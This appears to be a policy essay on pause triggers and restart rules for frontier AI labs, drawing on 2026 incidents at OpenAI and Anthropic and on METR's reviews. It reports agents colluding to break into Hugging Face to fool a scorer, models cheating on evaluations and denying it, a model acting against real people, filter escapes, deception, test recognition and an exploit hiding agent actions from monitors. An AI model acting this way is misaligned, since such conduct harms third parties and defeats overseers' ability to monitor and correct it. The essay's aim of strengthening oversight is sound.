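Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. On 17 July, OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

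OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. Three investigators spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first account (2026) had said they were after the test solutions.

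The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, left out OpenAI's safeguards and its response, and relied heavily on AI tools that the investigators said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

The attack happened while capable agents were running with tools and weak monitoring, so it was a strong reason to pause that activity. It was a weaker reason to stop pretraining, since a model at that stage isn't taking actions on a computer. OpenAI's early mistake about the motive also shows that a trigger should depend on what agents did, not why they did it, because staff can often establish what they did within hours.

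A suitable rule could have stopped the agents much earlier:

The incident trigger applies when agents reach a system, a network or other agents without authorisation. The lab stops the run at once and reports the incident to a named safety officer. The run may restart only when someone outside the team can explain the behaviour and show that the lab has dealt with its cause.

If staff had followed this rule on 27 June, they would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. If they had followed it in late May, they would have stopped it more than six weeks before. The duty to report matters because the leaders who handled the 5 July break-in did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The restart condition matters because OpenAI acted that day but repaired the flaws without dealing with the behaviour, and within days agents found a new way out.

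OpenAI has since adopted a narrower rule. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques during the investigation with this behaviour in mind. Even if the estimate is right, a day's warning is much less than the two weeks a plain rule about unauthorised access would have given. OpenAI is also working on severity levels for such behaviour and on clearer rules about who can pause a run.

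The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the major labs' models, has set a useful precedent. After agents in one of its tests acted against real people in August 2026, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests. By 1 October it had met all three and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

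Incident triggers go off only after something has happened, and they can also go off too often. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants labs to log every one and investigate the most serious. If a lab had to stop all training after each incident, it would have a reason to stop looking for them. METR's investigators said they had considered whether their report might similarly discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. A rule should therefore stop only the affected run after a minor incident, but treat any concealed incident as severe.

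### Losing the ability to assess a model

All these triggers work only if people can still test a model and see what it is doing. This is harder when tests are saturated. It is also harder when a model recognises a test, because it may then behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

Cheating can cause the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated. When asked, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning when they cheated, so reading their reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either.

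Evaluators also cannot assume that a model that misbehaves in a test would behave well outside one. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that in another AISI study, the model justified its actions by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, even after researchers had given it evidence that they were real. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper from December, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

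A clause has to turn this general worry into something that evaluators can check:

The assessment trigger goes off when evaluators can't show with 95% confidence that a listed ability is below its threshold, or that the lab's monitors catch at least 95% of planted misconduct.

To test the second condition, evaluators insert examples of misconduct into the records of agents' work and count how many the monitors flag. If the monitors flag all 60 examples, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. If the monitors miss two of the 60, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%, and the trigger goes off.

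Even a perfect result covers only the kinds of misconduct that the evaluators thought of, and a capable model may find others that are harder to spot. If the required level of confidence is too high, the trigger will go off for nearly every new model, and if it is too low, a lab can pass with a few weak tests.

### When the triggers disagree

Consider a hypothetical model that a lab is still training and uses only internally.

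| Trigger | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model passes 3 of the 10 hardest cyber tests; the threshold is 5 | Not met |
| Safeguards | Monitors cover 85% of its runs with tools; the lab's rule requires all of them | Met |
| Incident | Staff have found no unauthorised access | Not met |
| Assessment | In 3 of its 7 failures, its written reasoning suggests that it knew it was in a test | Met |

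A rule based only on ability or incidents would let training continue. But if the model deliberately failed those three tests, its true score could be 6, above the threshold. No incidents were recorded, but some could have been missed because nobody was monitoring 15% of the runs.

A combined rule could start a review when any one trigger goes off, and stop the model's training when two do, or when one is severe. Here the lab would have to stop. A pace trigger could count as a fifth. The rule should treat testing with tools as part of training, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The drafters also have to define "severe" in advance:

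| Trigger | Severe case |
|---|---|
| Ability | The model passes nearly all of the hardest practical tests |
| Safeguards | The lab has no reliable way to shut down the model's runs quickly |
| Incident | Agents break into another organisation, gain administrator control or disable monitoring |
| Assessment | Evaluators can neither limit the model's possible abilities nor monitor what it does |

Requiring two triggers for most stops limits the number caused by false alarms. Suppose each of the four triggers has a 5% chance of going off by mistake in a given quarter, independently of the others. The lab then has about a 19% chance of an unnecessary review, but only a 1.4% chance that two or more triggers go off by mistake and stop its training. The second figure would be higher in practice, because one bad test can affect several triggers. To limit this, the rule should count an unclear ability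 test only once, under assessment.

An incident and a missing safeguard should still count separately, even if one led to the other, because a lab with both has a problem and is unlikely to notice the next one. OpenAI had both on 27 June, when its agents were communicating without permission and its monitors did not cover the test. Under the combined rule, with monitoring as a required safeguard, OpenAI would have had to stop training the model that day.

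## Judging whether a trigger has been met: Anthropic in 2026

Even a well-drafted trigger has no effect until somebody decides that a lab has met it. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic and METR repeatedly assessed whether Anthropic had met its threshold for automated research. The company meets this threshold if AI could replace its researchers or if AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic's answer changed from a confident no to a yes, and for much of that time the evidence was close enough to the threshold for reasonable people to disagree.

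### February: a survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

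METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, lists serious faults in this survey. The lowest option was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while putting the chance at 40%, which is not "very low". The question also appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

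Five of the 16 gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that the company had strongly pressured anyone, but it received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with people who gave higher answers biases the result, because anyone who mistakenly answered too low gets no chance to correct it.

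METR's other main objection was that ruling out full automation isn't enough. If AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But evidence from public use isn't available for a model that the public can't use, and by May, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover.

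### August: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The 186-page report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that it was noticeably less confident than before because models had now saturated its best task-based tests too.

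This time Anthropic addressed acceleration directly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Zinner quotes Anthropic as writing that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated that the figures in it implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was therefore literally true, but readers of the public version alone couldn't have known that the company was within 2% of the threshold. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

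METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the date the risk report covered. But it thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early-warning threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it in July.

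A lab that judges its model to be just under the threshold can also avoid a compulsory outside check on that judgement. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Below the threshold, a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a formal role in Anthropic's governance, asks for one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, pointed out that the trust had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed this part of the report at Anthropic's invitation.

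### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR took no payment, though AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version.

METR saw far more data than outsiders normally do. Its summary, reproduced by thezvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, its training compute, its headcount, and its spending on AI agents over time. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring acceleration met METR's team often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that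 it considered too sensitive even for METR.

The main measurement was Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newest scores came from three unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October.

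Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range allows for problems that a confidence interval leaves out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in everyday work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

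METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration, and was confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, though it stressed that this number was very uncertain.

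Staff said AI was still mainly an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". But METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought.

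Finally, METR looked for anything likely to stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of chips for training or experiments, or of better algorithms, and found no major bottleneck. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. This finding is much weaker evidence than the index scores, and it doesn't rule out a bottleneck.

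### What an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 settles

The whole interval lies well above 1, so Anthropic's models were almost certainly improving faster on this index than before. Even METR's wider range starts at 1.3. But the threshold is at 2, and the interval runs from well below that to well above it. The data alone can't show on which side of the line Anthropic was. The answer depends on which side has to prove its case:

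| Wording of the rule | Result for an estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|
| Met if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not met |
| Met only if the whole interval is at or above 2 | Not met |
| Met unless the whole interval is below 2 | Met |

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify any of these. It requires only that AI "plausibly" caused much of the doubling, and it sets no standard of proof for the doubling itself.

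Waiting for better data wouldn't have helped much. If the estimate stayed at 1.9, lowering the top of the interval from 2.8 to 2 would mean shrinking the upper margin from 0.9 to 0.1, a factor of nine. Random error usually falls with the square root of the number of observations, so evaluators would need about 81 times as much data. Anthropic doesn't train nearly enough models for that, and the pace of progress would have changed long before it could. A rule therefore needs a default for unclear results near the threshold. For an early warning that leads only to a review, an unclear result should count as meeting the threshold.

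The baseline is a second source of doubt, and it works in Anthropic's favour. Part of the test compares the current pace with the one Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. If METR's figures are exactly right and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, other causes added 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one. The actual pace, at 1.9 times the old one, is about 1.6 times that. With the same 80% share, the index would have to rise about 2.7 times as fast as before October 2025 to satisfy this part of the test.

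That calculation relies on METR's 80%, which could be far off. It also assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace. The true ratio is higher if AI was already helping before October 2025. Still, the calculation shows that "models are improving twice as fast as last year" and "Anthropic has met its threshold" are different claims, although many readers of METR's findings treated them as the same.

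### Several answers in November

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, concluded from their report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The case for this is good. METR's best guess was that the pace had about doubled, AI was a plausible main cause, and there was no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. The policy also applies if Anthropic only expects a doubling. However, the best estimate on the index was slightly under 2, and it falls further short of 2 under the stricter baseline.

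Anthropic's position changed within weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a prospectus. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in an amended version of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next version, filed on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

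Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the day before that filing. In the system card, the document in which a lab reports its tests of a new model, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

| Date in 2026 | Who judged | Answer | What the answer covered |
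|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic | Not met | Its models as of 15 July |
| 2 November | Anthropic | "May imminently meet" it | The company's progress |
| 5 November | Outside reviewers | Plausibly met, though most of those involved leaned towards no | Its models as of 15 July |
| November | Ajeya Cotra | Seems to have been met | The company's progress up to October |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Not met, but uncertain | Mythos 5.2 alone |
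| 10 November | Anthropic | Met | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

These answers conflict less than they seem to, since they concern different dates and different things. Anthropic could have been below the threshold in July and above it by October. A system card is also a poor place to judge a trigger based on the pace of progress. Testing one model can show whether it can replace researchers, but measuring pace requires comparing a series of models. A lab could therefore truthfully write "this model has not met the threshold" in every card while its pace of progress doubled.

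The determination of 10 November is the hardest to assess. On the index, going from 1.9 to 2 would take only about 5% more speed. But Anthropic didn't say in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone following Anthropic's safety publications but not its share sale could easily have missed the determination.

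### What changed after the declaration

In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Twenty days later, Amodei announced the pretraining delay, the 14-day waiting period and a hold on general releases of new frontier models. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards.

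According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that the training run was delayed to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The run had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have decided to postpone it before declaring the threshold met, and the order of events doesn't show that one caused the other.

No rule seems to have required any of these steps. The policy's list of planned safeguards does not include a pause, and Anthropic had already met one of its goals, on jailbreaks, almost three months early.

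The two clauses that can force a delay probably didn't apply either. Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. Amodei says the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it would also have been very hard to show that every such rival had its risks under control.

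Even a compulsory outside review may be delayed. The policy's detailed review procedure applies when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on future models, so it avoided saying that any existing model had crossed it. The policy also gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis, but that period starts only when the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Otherwise, its next regular risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

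This makes November a poor test of whether a lab will admit to meeting a trigger when doing so would require major sacrifices. Declaring the threshold met obliged Anthropic to do little that it wasn't already doing. If the declaration had required it to stop all training, the company would have had strong reasons to wait for more data, and it could have plausibly cited the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 as an excuse.

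### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

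McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

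The redactions make some findings harder to check than others. Readers can see the index scores and the estimate of 1.9, and can compare them with public benchmarks for the released models. The claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is much harder to assess because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it, along with the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share, and Anthropic said it based its determination five days later on that kind of evidence.

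An unredacted review isn't necessarily more informative. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it removed nothing. But the reviewers, who described their review as relatively lightweight, worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report, so they had seen much less that was worth hiding. The May review also appeared without redactions, although Anthropic had a similar veto. A rule that simply banned redactions would probably lead labs to show evaluators less.

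McCandlish's argument is reasonable against publishing everything, since rivals can read whatever the public can, but weak against showing the report in confidence to officials who have the power to act on it. thezvi wants the US Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Anthropic's policy already contains part of a better arrangement. In a formal outside review, the company may withhold information from reviewers only when necessary to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers must state publicly whether they think the redactions in the public version are justified, and whether any redaction affects a disagreement they have with the company. They can't reveal confidential information, but readers at least learn whether someone who has seen the redacted evidence thinks the company had good reason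 to redact it.

### Rules for making the judgement

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They inform the board and the trust afterwards, and need their approval only if the case for continuing relies heavily on what competitors are doing. This leaves the decision to the people who know the most about the company's models, but they also have the most to lose if a trigger has been met. An outside evaluator should publish its own judgment of whether the trigger has been met, and if it disagrees with the lab, the lab should act as if the trigger has been met until they resolve the disagreement.

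The evaluator needs the scores and training dates of every model, released or not. If a lab may rely on expectations, it should also give the evaluator a written forecast, with numbers and dates, before the models in question finish training, so that the evaluator can later compare it with the results. Without that record, the lab could change whether it claims to expect a doubling to suit its interests.

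The answer also has to come sooner. Anthropic declared the threshold met 118 days after the date its August report covered. At 1.9 times the old pace, its models progressed as much in that time as they would previously have done in more than seven months. A full investigation like METR's can't be very quick, but METR obtained its figure of 1.97 from numbers already in the private report. Under the policy, formal reviewers should comment within 30 days of receiving a report. If METR had received the August report on the day of publication and kept to that limit, readers would have learned in mid-September, more than seven weeks earlier than they did, that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold.

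A clause covering these points might read:

Within 30 days of receiving the lab's figures, the evaluator publishes an estimate, its margin of error and a finding of "met", "not met" or "unclear". The lab treats "unclear" as "met" and begins a review. The lab may redact evidence but not the finding, the estimate or the margin. A named public authority receives the full text.

Under this clause, a figure of 1.97 with any realistic margin of error would have counted as unclear. Anthropic would have had to begin a review by mid-September, while Model 3 was finishing training and before Model 4 had finished.

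## What stops, for how long, and what allows work to resume

When a trigger goes off, a lab has to decide which work to stop. Stopping one activity leaves the risks of the others:

| What the lab stops | Risk this reduces | Risk this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A more capable model that thieves could steal or the lab could lose control of | Existing models, which reinforcement learning can still make stronger |
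| Reinforcement learning | Agents breaking out during training, and rewards that teach a model to cheat | New base models, and staff's use of finished ones |
| Use of a new model for AI research | Hidden faults passing to its successors, and a faster self-improvement loop | Damage the model does in other work; older models still speed up research |
| Wider internal use | Agents harming company systems or leaking data | Break-outs during training and testing |
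| Release | Misuse by customers and criminals | Everything that can go wrong inside the company |

The work a lab stops has to fit what triggered the pause. If AI is speeding up its own development, delaying a release does almost nothing about it, while keeping the newest model out of AI research directly weakens the feedback loop. The pause should also cover easy substitutes for the stopped work. A lab that stops only pretraining can use the idle chips for reinforcement learning and still end up with a much stronger model.

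Some work has to continue during a pause, because researchers can't learn whether a model is safe without running it. After its August pause, OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to its more secure systems before moving other work. A rule for pausing should list the exempt work in advance, or staff will argue about it during the pause.

### Keeping a model inside the company

A release hold protects the public from misuse, but staff may keep giving the model code, passwords and long tasks. The unreleased model may also have fewer protections than a public one. After the Hugging Face attack, Transformer pointed out that models were running without guardrails inside AI companies.

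On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

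Anthropic is right about that, and OpenAI had already run into the problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a few staff a model trained for long tasks, then withdrew access because the model failed in new ways that the tests before internal deployment had missed. OpenAI built new tests and safeguards before restoring limited access. According to IT Brief UK, it had not seen the model seriously circumvent its safeguards in the several weeks since. Nobody outside the company had used the model, so a release hold would not have prevented these failures.

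A long release hold also deprives outsiders of the kind of evidence from public use that METR relied on when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6. If a lab delays a release because it doesn't trust the model, it should restrict internal use too, at least for agents with access to important systems.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

| Stop | What it covered | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
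| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, tests, other research, customer products |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Its other training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Work on weaker models |
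| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, in November | Development of new models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next large model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, product releases |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days | Safety research with the new model, all research with older ones |

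OpenAI's first stop was broader than the two-week pause suggests. As soon as it discovered the Hugging Face attack, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job separately. The job-by-job pause on Astra followed on 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

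Engineers used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and from one another, attack their own defences and extend monitoring. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the runs it covers. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and customer products continued in the meantime. OpenAI's agents were still doing about three days of research work for each day of human labour, so most of the self-improvement loop continued. By early September, Fortune reported, the company had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

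Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents of its own, including the one in which Mythos 5 acted against real people in an AISI test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. About 150 product engineers had been moving to security work since April, well before the pause.

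OpenAI stopped work again after a model in training found a gap, on 20 September, in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet. The model was looking for information about a person, and its search tool had returned irrelevant results. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI ended that run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

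This pause had a much clearer purpose than the August one. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much other software. OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, so a pause doesn't depend on each team having its own way to shut down.

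The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, was a release hold. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) called the hold one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the hold didn't delay its next product for long. That release alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had found and removed the cause of the deception.

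Anthropic's pretraining delay was the only one of these stops that, according to the company, was not prompted by an incident. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, as Tech Trenches noticed, so it made the decision before it declared its acceleration threshold met. Amodei announced the delay to a wider public on 30 November as a way to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment.

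Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and was revising its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, though the number of repairs is weak evidence of how many serious weaknesses remain.

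Customers noticed little of this. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, although it was withholding some newer models from general release until it could detect misuse better.

### What a reassessment should contain

The September incident shows why a lab should write down what its safety depends on. In its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption was wrong. Because OpenAI had written it down, staff could tell which part of the argument had failed and what they had to test again.

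A reassessment should therefore begin with a list of such assumptions, with the evidence for each and the result that would disprove it. Then the lab has to explain what set off the trigger. If the trigger was an incident, engineers should be able to reproduce the failure and show that the repair stops it. They should also look for the same behaviour in other runs, since a model that has found one way around its restrictions may have tried several.

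The lab should next check what the model has already influenced. Labs use models to write training data and grade other models' answers, so a fault can pass to a successor even after the lab has stopped the original. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for a training process that makes all these uses easy to trace. A lab that can't trace them may have to treat the successor as affected too.

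Alignment tests also have to account for models that recognise they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal to track this recognition and set levels at which it blocks further work. The safety case for resuming training also has to cover the strongest model the lab expects to have before its next review, because a model that is safe when training resumes may be much more capable three months later.

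OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover internal deployment or release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a separate safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Both reviews are needed because each step gives a model access to different things.

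### Writing the restart conditions

The condition for ending a stop can be a date, evidence, or both. A date is easy to check, but work resumes even if nobody has fixed the problem. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period works this way. Requiring evidence makes the restart depend on whether the danger has been addressed, but the lab may accept weak evidence because it wants to get back to work.

The length of OpenAI's August stop depended on evidence. Its safety vice president, Amelia Glaese, said that teams would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI wouldn't say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace. It wanted "more evidence of alignment" for its largest run but didn't say how much.

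In September the company promised to resume only once it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming". Validation is a proper condition because it can fail, but the company could meet the red-teaming requirement by attacking its own system to look for weaknesses, whatever it found. Anthropic's condition for January is vaguer. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

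Setting a required number of test attempts helps, but testing alone can't establish the very low escape rates a lab needs. If a lab makes n independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the limit is 1%, so a lab that runs 10,000 similar tasks could still see up to 100 escapes. The real number should be lower, because deliberate attacks are harder to stop than ordinary work. Before resuming work, the lab also has to understand what caused the original failure and have working monitors behind the safeguard.

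OpenAI's guidelines give several senior leaders a veto over a training run, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They also hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This is better than leaving the decision to one person, but all of these leaders work for the company that loses time during a pause. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found an exploit in OpenAI's internal systems that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. An outsider should therefore check the repairs and also sign off before work resumes.

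A restart clause might read:

The lab may resume the stopped work only after at least 30 days, and only if it meets five conditions. First, it must have explained the cause in writing, and an outside evaluator must have confirmed that the repair works. Second, the lab's strongest available model must have failed to defeat the repaired safeguards in 300 attempts chosen by the evaluator. Third, the lab's monitors must catch at least 95% of planted misconduct, with 95% confidence. Fourth, its safety case must cover the strongest model it expects to have before the next review. Fifth, the head of safety, the chief scientist and the evaluator must all have approved the restart in writing, and anyone who refuses must give written reasons. Until the lab meets all five, it reports to its board every 30 days on what is missing. If the same failure happens again, the 30 days start over.

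The minimum period applies to stops that cover a whole model. It removes the temptation to rush the evidence, since a lab that finishes in a week must still wait out the period. A stop for a simple fault in a single run could have a minimum of a few days or none. The numbers in the second and third conditions are starting points, and a drafter should tighten them if one failure could do great harm.

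The clause sets no maximum length for the pause, because an end date would reward a lab for waiting instead of fixing the problem. That could leave a lab stuck if a condition proved impossible to meet. The people who oversee the rule could then change the condition, but they should publish their reasons and shouldn't let the lab make the change alone.

### Are these pauses too short?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is hopelessly inadequate. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach an AI that the company can no longer stop, six waits would add only 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a law would add 360 to 540 days.

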